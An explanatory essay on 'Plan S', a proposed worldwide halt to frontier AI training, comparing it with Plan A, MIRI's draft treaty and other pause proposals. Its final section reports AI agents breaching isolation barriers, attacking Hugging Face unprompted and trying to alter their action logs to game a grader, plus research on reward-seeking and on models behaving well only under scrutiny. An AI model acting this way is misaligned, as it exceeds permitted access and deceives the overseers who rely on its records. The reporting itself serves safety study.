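# Plan S: A Global Halt to Frontier AI Development and Its Political Feasibility

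## What Plan S is and where it comes from

Plan S is a proposal for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, the work of making the most capable general-purpose AI systems even more capable. The United States and China would lead the halt and other countries would join, while existing AI systems would keep running. The proposal comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project about how governments should handle the approach of machines smarter than people. Plan S is one of the scenario's five options and is labeled "Shut it all down".

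The authors come close to recommending Plan S, but they prefer Plan A, a deal between the US and China under which AI keeps advancing, slowly and under inspection, until superintelligence arrives around 2040. The two plans differ largely in which parts of AI development they would stop, so it helps to know how companies build these systems.

### How companies build and improve AI

A frontier model starts as an enormous collection of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips feed text (and now images, code and video) through the model, compare its guess about the next fragment of a word with the real one, and adjust the parameters to make the next guess slightly better. After trillions of fragments, the model has a broad command of language, many facts and some ability to reason. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and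 after that by reinforcement learning. The model attempts huge numbers of tasks, such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. This later stage was once a minor final step, but it now takes a large share of the effort and has produced many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming.

Engineers measure all this work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is

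compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of text fragments).

By this rule, training a hypothetical model of realistic size, with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of text, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the field's usual reference chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A single H100 would therefore need about 9,500 years to train the model, and a data centre with 100,000 of them would need five weeks.

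Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. The parameters stay fixed, and each fragment of output takes about two operations per parameter. An answer of a thousand fragments therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is on paper five seconds of work for one H100, or a sixty-billionth of the training run. (The total computation used to run models is still large, because so many people use them.) A government could therefore in principle forbid large training runs and leave chatbots and coding assistants switched on. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the same chips do both jobs and reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on tasks repeatedly.

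AI progress comes from more compute, which means more chips, better chips or longer training runs, and from better algorithms, which give the same capability for less compute. These gains multiply, so a company that quadruples its compute in a year and triples the efficiency of its algorithms gets the effect of twelve times the compute. If a ban covered only big training runs, algorithms could keep improving, and a run that once took a giant data centre would eventually fit into a smaller and less conspicuous one.

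Chips are also easier for a government to control than algorithms. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories can make them, and most of the chips sit in data centres the size of small cities. A government can switch off these data centres. An algorithm may fit on a few pages or in somebody's head, and nobody can take it back once it has leaked.

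So far, people have done most of the work of finding better algorithms. If AI systems took over that work, progress could feed on itself, because better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. The runaway version of this is known as an intelligence explosion. *What Is AI 2040?* (Ryuta Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements, sets out the scenario's timetable if companies race. In early 2030, AI takes over the writing of code, and research on AI software runs at five times its present speed. It runs at 25 times that speed by the middle of the year, and at between 250 and 2,000 times by the end. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031, with research going 10,000 times as fast as today.

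Those are guesses, and experiments take chips and time no matter how clever the researcher is. But the case for acting early depends on something like this happening, because governments would have almost no time to react if AI went from ordinary software to superintelligence in about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, expects it to happen sooner than it does in the scenario. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 was about 50 percent.

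Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because tuning rewards behaviour that looks good to a grader, and a model can learn to behave that way for many different reasons. Nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters and say with confidence what its aims are. With present systems, developers can usually notice a failure and train again, but the worry is that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims might be able to stop them.

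### The AI Futures Project and its five plans

The AI Futures Project is an American research nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and one large individual donor. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast that described step by step how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo used to work on governance at OpenAI. The forecast had two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading developers slow down. The group said explicitly that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

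Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A. Press coverage tends to put Kokotajlo first, but Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. The AI Futures Project announced it on 9 July 2026 as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The authors stress that they do not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but the rest of the story is roughly what they think would follow if governments did.

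The story form has a purpose. The authors hold that most AI policy proposals fall apart once somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of the proposal succeeding, and they call this test "scenario scrutiny". They set out to put their own plan through it. In the story AI dominates the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president has to choose among five courses. Hamamoto reports the estimates that Lifland attached to them in a supplement:

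| Plan | What the United States does | Time from AI that automates coding to AI able to seize control | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Agrees with China to advance slowly, with mutual inspection and open research | about 6 years | 72% |
| B: confront China | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C: spend the lead | Lets the leading American company use up part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years (1.5 with domestic regulation) | 40% (45%) |
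| D: race | Lets companies go on at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% |
| S: halt | Agrees with China and others to stop frontier development | no estimate | no estimate |

"Takeover" here means that AI systems with aims nobody intended take control from people. The percentages are Lifland's median estimates, assuming the government attempts each plan from early 2029, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Under somewhat looser assumptions, two coauthors differ widely on the chance of avoiding takeover in a race, with Kokotajlo giving 10 percent and Greenblatt 55 percent. Despite these differences, the authors agree that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The last row, for Plan S, is empty, so the table can't be used to compare S with A numerically, which is the comparison that matters most for a halt.

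Plan A, a proposed slowdown, is the main alternative to Plan S. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists its four principles. Governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions to buy time. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train frontier models. Many companies in many countries reach a similar level, so that no single project gets far ahead. And progress stays reversible, because if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan aimed to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than the one year it might take on the present course. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, remark that even this slowdown would feel faster than any period in human history.

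Plan A's scenario also begins with something close to a halt, when the two governments suspend all new training runs in 2029. Companies may keep running their existing models, while inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres and fit devices to confirm that nobody is training new ones. Research starts again in 2030. From then on, the plan relies on compute for most of its progress and holds back algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and objects that all this hardware would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. Plan S starts with a similar suspension but keeps it in place.

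In the scenario, Plan S is a lasting pause on frontier development, while development continues under Plan A. By the autumn of 2026, however, some people were using "Plan A" for any coordinated global pause. For example, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi (2026) describes Alexander as a supporter of "a global pause, or what he calls Plan A".

### The outline of Plan S

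The Plan S branch opens with a new president who tells the country, "What we need is for nobody to build god", and asks the world for a moratorium. China agrees. In Hamamoto's summary, the two governments and their partners then track most of the world's AI chips and check that none of them are running large training jobs. They also ban research into better algorithms, the other source of AI progress. By the target date, the end of 2030, the coalition, called the Consortium, covers 99 percent of the world's AI compute and all of its capacity to make advanced chips.

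Ordinary users lose little at first. Data centres stay open, existing models keep working, and the amount of AI that people can use roughly doubles, because chips previously used for training now run models for customers. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate to the Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use around half of their compute for research and development.

In the story, secret projects spring up in many places despite the halt. They stay small partly because of enforcement and partly because AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, so talented people go elsewhere. Even when Plan S works as intended, frontier AI still advances, at a tenth of its earlier speed or less.

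It is less clear how long the halt should last. Hamamoto calls Plan S an indefinite halt, but reports that Lifland's supplement defines it as a halt to frontier progress for at least a few years, which is a much weaker commitment. The story does not settle the matter. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why Plan S did not use the extra time to enhance human intelligence. One of the authors explained that the side scenarios, including S, were written in less detail than the main one, and that he or she had "trailed off" and left the ending ambiguous. The same reply suggests that the time might be used to prepare for superintelligence, which people might build "in a few decades" in a world where, for example, the burden of proof had moved onto the builders or reliable lie detectors were in common use. On that reading, Plan S is a long postponement that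 someone eventually has to decide to end.

The authors take Plan S seriously as a rival to Plan A. When another reader in that discussion wanted to ban all new models but let existing ones run, which is more or less Plan S, one of the authors replied that the team had included Plan S as "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A". The supplement on the alternatives puts it first among the plans that might compete with Plan A. The authors also grant that a halt is simpler, and so harder for well-meaning officials to botch, because nobody has to judge year after year how much more capability is safe. They still prefer Plan A, mainly because they expect a halt to break down eventually. They give no separate probability that governments will adopt Plan S and count it under "Other".

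The day after publication, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, that nobody had publicly gamed out any of the competing proposals in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and that proposals without such treatment are more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions. This applies to Plan S too, which its proposers think might be the best option available but, by their own standard, have hardly examined.

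The idea of a halt predates the name Plan S. In a March 2023 essay in *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too little. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement for such a halt, which includes much of the legal and technical detail that the Plan S story leaves out.

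### The frontier in December 2026

The president in the story acts in 2029, when AI research is about to be automated. A halt in December 2026 would come at an earlier stage of the technology. The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, which can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. On a literal reading, a halt that let existing models run would include these, so researchers whom the government had told to stop could keep using them inside the companies.

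## What would stop and what would continue

A halt under Plan S is a complete stop to frontier AI development, both training new models and researching better methods. It has to bind every country and company that could continue development alone. It may have an end date, a condition for ending, or neither. People can keep using the AI they already have.

### Policies that resemble a halt

A slowdown lets frontier AI development continue at a deliberately reduced pace. Under Plan A, more capable models are still approved from time to time, and life changes fast. In 80,000 Hours' summary, only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A halt would end these approvals. Some progress may still happen, as it does in the Plan S story, but governments would be trying to prevent it.

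Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI forever. Plan S and MIRI's draft agreement would postpone it, though possibly for decades.

A ban on superintelligence alone would permit everything short of it. This is easier to support because it would not affect ordinary AI products. But developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a company could break the ban without meaning to. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of MIRI's draft compared this to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should stop well before the edge because they can't see it.

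Other proposals would stop development only when a model fails a safety test. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, proposed one such scheme, called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. Public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law could get developers to comply.

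Such a pause imposes little burden until somebody finds a danger, which is a big political advantage over a halt. The objection is that the finding may come too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their conference paper on MIRI's draft, that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train, which takes much more intrusive measures.

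*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, proposes an intermediate option. Governments would build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop AI development worldwide, and decide later whether to use it. Its open questions include which capabilities should trigger a halt and how many false alarms are tolerable.

### Five proposals compared

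The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the six-month pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies did not pause. Many models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so the letter is now mainly of historical interest.

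In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that the signatories would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or what governments should forbid in the meantime. People who want a halt and people who want development to continue until just short of superintelligence can both sign it.

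Barnett and Scher's Halt, the broadest of the five, is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It could cover a model's initial training, later tuning and everyday use. Barnett and Scher expect it to begin with a short pause of months to years, perhaps in the United States alone, while governments prepare a moratorium that could last decades.

Six months later MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which includes both of them, published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft lets people keep running existing models under supervision. Scher and colleagues say they were trying to balance costs and benefits, and admit they may not have done so well.

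Like the draft, Plan S would leave existing models on. According to *AI 2040*, as quoted by the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, the best versions of Plan S "acknowledge that the deal will eventually end" and treat stopping as a first step.

| Proposal | What it would ban | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time, with shared safety protocols in place |
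| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Developing and deploying frontier AI | Possibly decades | Justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above set amounts of compute, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Unlimited | No condition in the text |
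| Plan S | Frontier training and research into better algorithms | Indefinitely, or at least a few years | Left open |

Article XV of the draft gives it "unlimited duration", the standard treaty term for having no expiry date. The articles contain no test for when training may resume. In their paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Under the draft's own rules, though, resuming would in practice require the United States and China to agree to amend it, because they form the initial Executive Council and either can block a change.

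### The scope of MIRI's draft

Article I forbids member states to develop superintelligence or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test a model for that, so under the draft, anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The limits are on compute, which can be measured by counting operations. MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it's trained.

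| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, methods from an approved list only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with the same possibility of exemption |

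These limits are well below the frontier. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the ban begins at about a hundredth of that. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that replaced its chatbot with one of the same quality, trained from scratch by the same methods, would break the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better methods will let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model by the time governments sign an agreement. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships.

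Article V would require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, but three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed the limit. Chips in separate places also count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they are used for the same job. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

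The 16-chip limit fits the training limits. The authors calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore do small experiments freely, but a forbidden run would take a very long time.

Article VI would let factories keep making AI chips if inspectors can track each chip from the factory to a declared facility. The Executive Council may cap annual production so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. Article VII permits data centres to run existing models as long as inspectors can confirm that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training. If inspectors can't confirm this, the operator has to switch the chips off, so the promised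 access to existing AI depends on how well verification works.

Article VIII also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips.

### Hard cases

The draft limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 billion fragments of text. A developer could use it to teach a chatbot recent news or correct an unwanted behavior. The limit is less than a thousandth of the compute in the earlier trillion-parameter example, so it would rule out the large reinforcement-learning runs behind recent gains in mathematics and programming. The definitions have no rule for adding up successive runs, so a developer might attempt ten runs of slightly under 10²³ FLOP each. Inspectors could refuse, because every run above 10²²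 FLOP needs their approval, but negotiators would do better to close the gap in the text.

Programmers can also get more out of a model without changing its parameters, for example by writing better prompts or by giving it a browser, a memory and other copies of itself to work with. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes these techniques. Yet the commentary on Article VIII counts better algorithms for *running* models as algorithmic progress, which the research ban is meant to stop. So the draft appears to let people use existing techniques but might ban them from inventing better ones. MIRI recognizes the risk that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at something critical, and wants the technical body to watch for it.

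Giving a model more compute per question is a bigger loophole. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, and the draft sets no fixed limit on how long they work. It caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the same amount of compute would let a trillion-parameter model write about 500 billion fragments of text, and a company could use that much on one research problem. Plan S would make this easier because it would move training chips to running models.

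MIRI's researchers accepted the loophole because in August 2025 they thought existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That judgement looks much weaker for the models of December 2026. They did warn that monitoring what models are doing will get harder the longer governments wait, and might even become impossible.

Article VIII permits and encourages AI research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. However, the compute limits apply to every kind of AI, and the draft defines AI so broadly that its drafters think the definition may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers. A large protein model could therefore exceed a limit meant for chatbots, in which case the technical body may grant an exemption, even above 10²⁴ FLOP,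 unless the United States or China vetoes it. I expect the disputes to be about general models presented as scientific ones, such as a language model that a company trains mostly on chemistry papers and describes as a laboratory tool.

Openly released models are harder still to control, because anyone can download the parameters and no government can recall the copies. MIRI researchers estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open. They concluded that governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications. Governments could do even that only imperfectly, because at the speed given above, 16 undeclared H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. A patient group could tune an open model in private without approval and publish the result. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how far capable models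 can spread before an Off Switch stops being feasible.

Some of the same rules would hinder safety research. Researchers could study existing models and train small ones without permission, and the draft lists safety evaluations among the activities that may be exempted. But runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the approved list. A researcher with a new way of training models to be honest would need the method added to the list, or an exemption, before trying it at a realistic scale. The technical body would have reason to hesitate before agreeing, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

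### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

Suppose that governments adopt the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but research on algorithms continues. Scher and colleagues use a rate of progress at which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a run at the limit is then worth

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

at today's efficiency. After three years that's 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵. After six years it's 729 times as much, or 7.3 × 10²⁶, which is more than the trillion-parameter example would take today. A developer could then match a 2026 frontier model without breaking the rule.

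The rate is uncertain, and small differences compound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Applied to the same limit, those figures give:

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Worth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years | After six years |
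|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14.3 months | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Halves every 8.4 months | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Falls to a third every year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Halves every 4.5 months | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁸ |

A legal training run would overtake today's largest runs within three years at the fastest of these rates, but would still fall short of them after six years at the slowest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports an even higher median rate, about tenfold a year, from direct comparisons between models, but it had little data and describes the method as quite unreliable.

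Governments could respond by lowering the limit. To hold capability constant at the threefold rate, they would have to cut it to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years and to 1.4 × 10²¹ after six, an amount sixteen H100s could perform in a day. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change. But a lower limit means more machines to monitor, and Scher and colleagues expect that the trend would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as compute.

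There is good reason to think the example overstates the danger from small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) removed important innovations from models one at a time to measure how much each had contributed. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In small training runs, the paper could account for less than a factor of 100, and further experiments suggested that the most valuable innovations help mainly at large scale. If that pattern holds, a limit on compute would weaken more slowly for somebody with 16 chips than the threefold rate implies. The pattern is less reassuring about runs near 10²⁴ FLOP, which are large enough to benefit from many of those innovations.

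### Data-centre moratoriums as a substitute

Some campaigners would rather stop data-centre construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and a coalition of civil-society groups have called for a moratorium on new data centres in the United States. This would be simpler than a halt because giant building sites are hard to hide, Congress can act without a treaty, and officials don't have to judge what a model can do. It would also slow the growth of compute, one of the main sources of progress. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

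A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for a more ambitious version called "Plan A*". Under this plan, governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue, on the theory that researchers short of chips make slower progress. The commenter thought that in many circumstances this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. A moratorium on new American data centres would restrict compute much less, because existing ones would stay open and other countries could keep building.

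In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject the American moratorium, even though they want a worldwide ban on superintelligence and work at ControlAI, which campaigns for one. They expect companies to respond by training in the data centres they already have, spending more on algorithms, and building abroad, in places such as the United Arab Emirates. They also expect Chinese companies to carry on as before, so the United States would give up economic and military strength for nothing. Leahy and Alfour would prefer an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

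Leahy and Alfour use GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to show how much algorithms can achieve without new buildings. Training it may have cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of this nearly 600-fold fall comes from cheaper computing. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would account for a factor of about six over seven years. Better methods would then explain a factor of roughly 90. This is still a large gain, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a frontier model would get cheaper.

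The objections about China and relocation apply to a moratorium in one country. A worldwide moratorium would answer them, but it would need much the same agreement between the United States and China as a halt would, and companies could still legally train new models in existing data centres.

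## The argument for a halt, premise by premise

People argue for a halt in many ways, but most versions rest on five premises:

1. AI could soon exceed human control, because it is beginning to automate its own improvement.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably.
3. Failure could be irreversible.
4. More time would make success more likely.
5. Measures short of a halt would not buy enough time, or are easier to get wrong.

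Larsen, Kokotajlo and their coauthors accept the first four premises but reject the fifth, so they recommend a slowdown instead of a halt. People who regard AI as an ordinary technology usually reject the first premise, and so have little reason to worry about the rest. Even someone who accepts all five has to weigh the case for a halt against the medical and economic benefits it would delay.

### AI is beginning to automate its own improvement

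In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes two views of whether this has begun. Some observers see AI researchers' growing use of AI as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using better tools for work they still direct.

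OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how coding agents, meaning models that work through a task on their own, contribute to the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

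OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, found that by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day. This figure measures running time, not results. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

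Simple arithmetic explains how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does half the work of research ten times faster, research overall goes only 1.8 times faster. If it does 90 percent of the work at that speed, research goes 5.3 times faster, and at 99 percent, 9.2 times faster. One would therefore expect DeepMind's result at an early stage even if a large acceleration is coming, but also if the last tenth of the work turns out to be very hard to automate. OpenAI expects compute and the tasks that agents do worst to become the main bottlenecks.

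In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the phrase for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI improving itself unaided, so the remark conflicts less with the October finding than it seems to. The October finding should also count for more because it is a measurement, which is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview.

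Full automation would still not guarantee an explosion, because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that they do more of it as software becomes more efficient. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three go like this:

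| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates until it reaches a limit the model leaves out, such as the supply of chips for experiments, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows down even with no people involved. Nobody knows the value well, partly because companies have increased their staff and compute at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whose objections appear in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks steeply diminishing returns make runaway progress unlikely, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

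The broadest objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and argue that adoption will take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took around forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, because people decide what access an AI system gets. In a reaction that Zvi quotes, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has a similar view, describes "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't.

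This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden economic change, including the ones in *AI 2040*. It applies less to research inside AI companies, which can adopt their own products at once. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, though some of the increase comes from a move to more expensive models. An intelligence explosion could begin inside AI companies before hospitals and law firms had adopted the technology.

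The evidence so far supports the premise as worded, that AI *could* soon exceed human control, but doesn't show that this is likely by any particular year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is probably right that most of the disagreement over slowing down is about how likely this is, and how soon. He would oppose a slowdown if AI were certain to remain a normal technology, would lean towards one if superintelligence were due in 2030, and has no idea which is the case.

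### Nobody yet knows how to align such systems

OpenAI conceded in its September report that it did not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement with aligned systems, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had got around the barriers between them and begun exchanging messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand the automated grader that would score their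 work. Some also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the grader would check those records.

The agents were pursuing a good score by means their developers would have forbidden, and none of this looks like a bid for power. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, investigated where such a tendency might come from in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of one OpenAI model, o3, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often. Because the run left out safety training, the result is only weak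 evidence of how strong the tendency is in finished products. Developers can't simply do without reinforcement learning, though, because many of the recent gains in capability come from it.

There is also evidence of progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, also in Zvi's collection, expects this sort of progress to continue without government action, because alignment and control are useful in a product.

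However, both the experiment and the market address only failures that somebody can see. A company can train a model to stop flattering users because it can count how often the model does so. But an AI system that behaves well only when it expects scrutiny would pass the same tests as one with good aims, and customers would be equally happy with either. Penalizing the cheating that graders catch might even teach a model to hide it better. The agents that tried to alter their records were attempting a similar kind of concealment.

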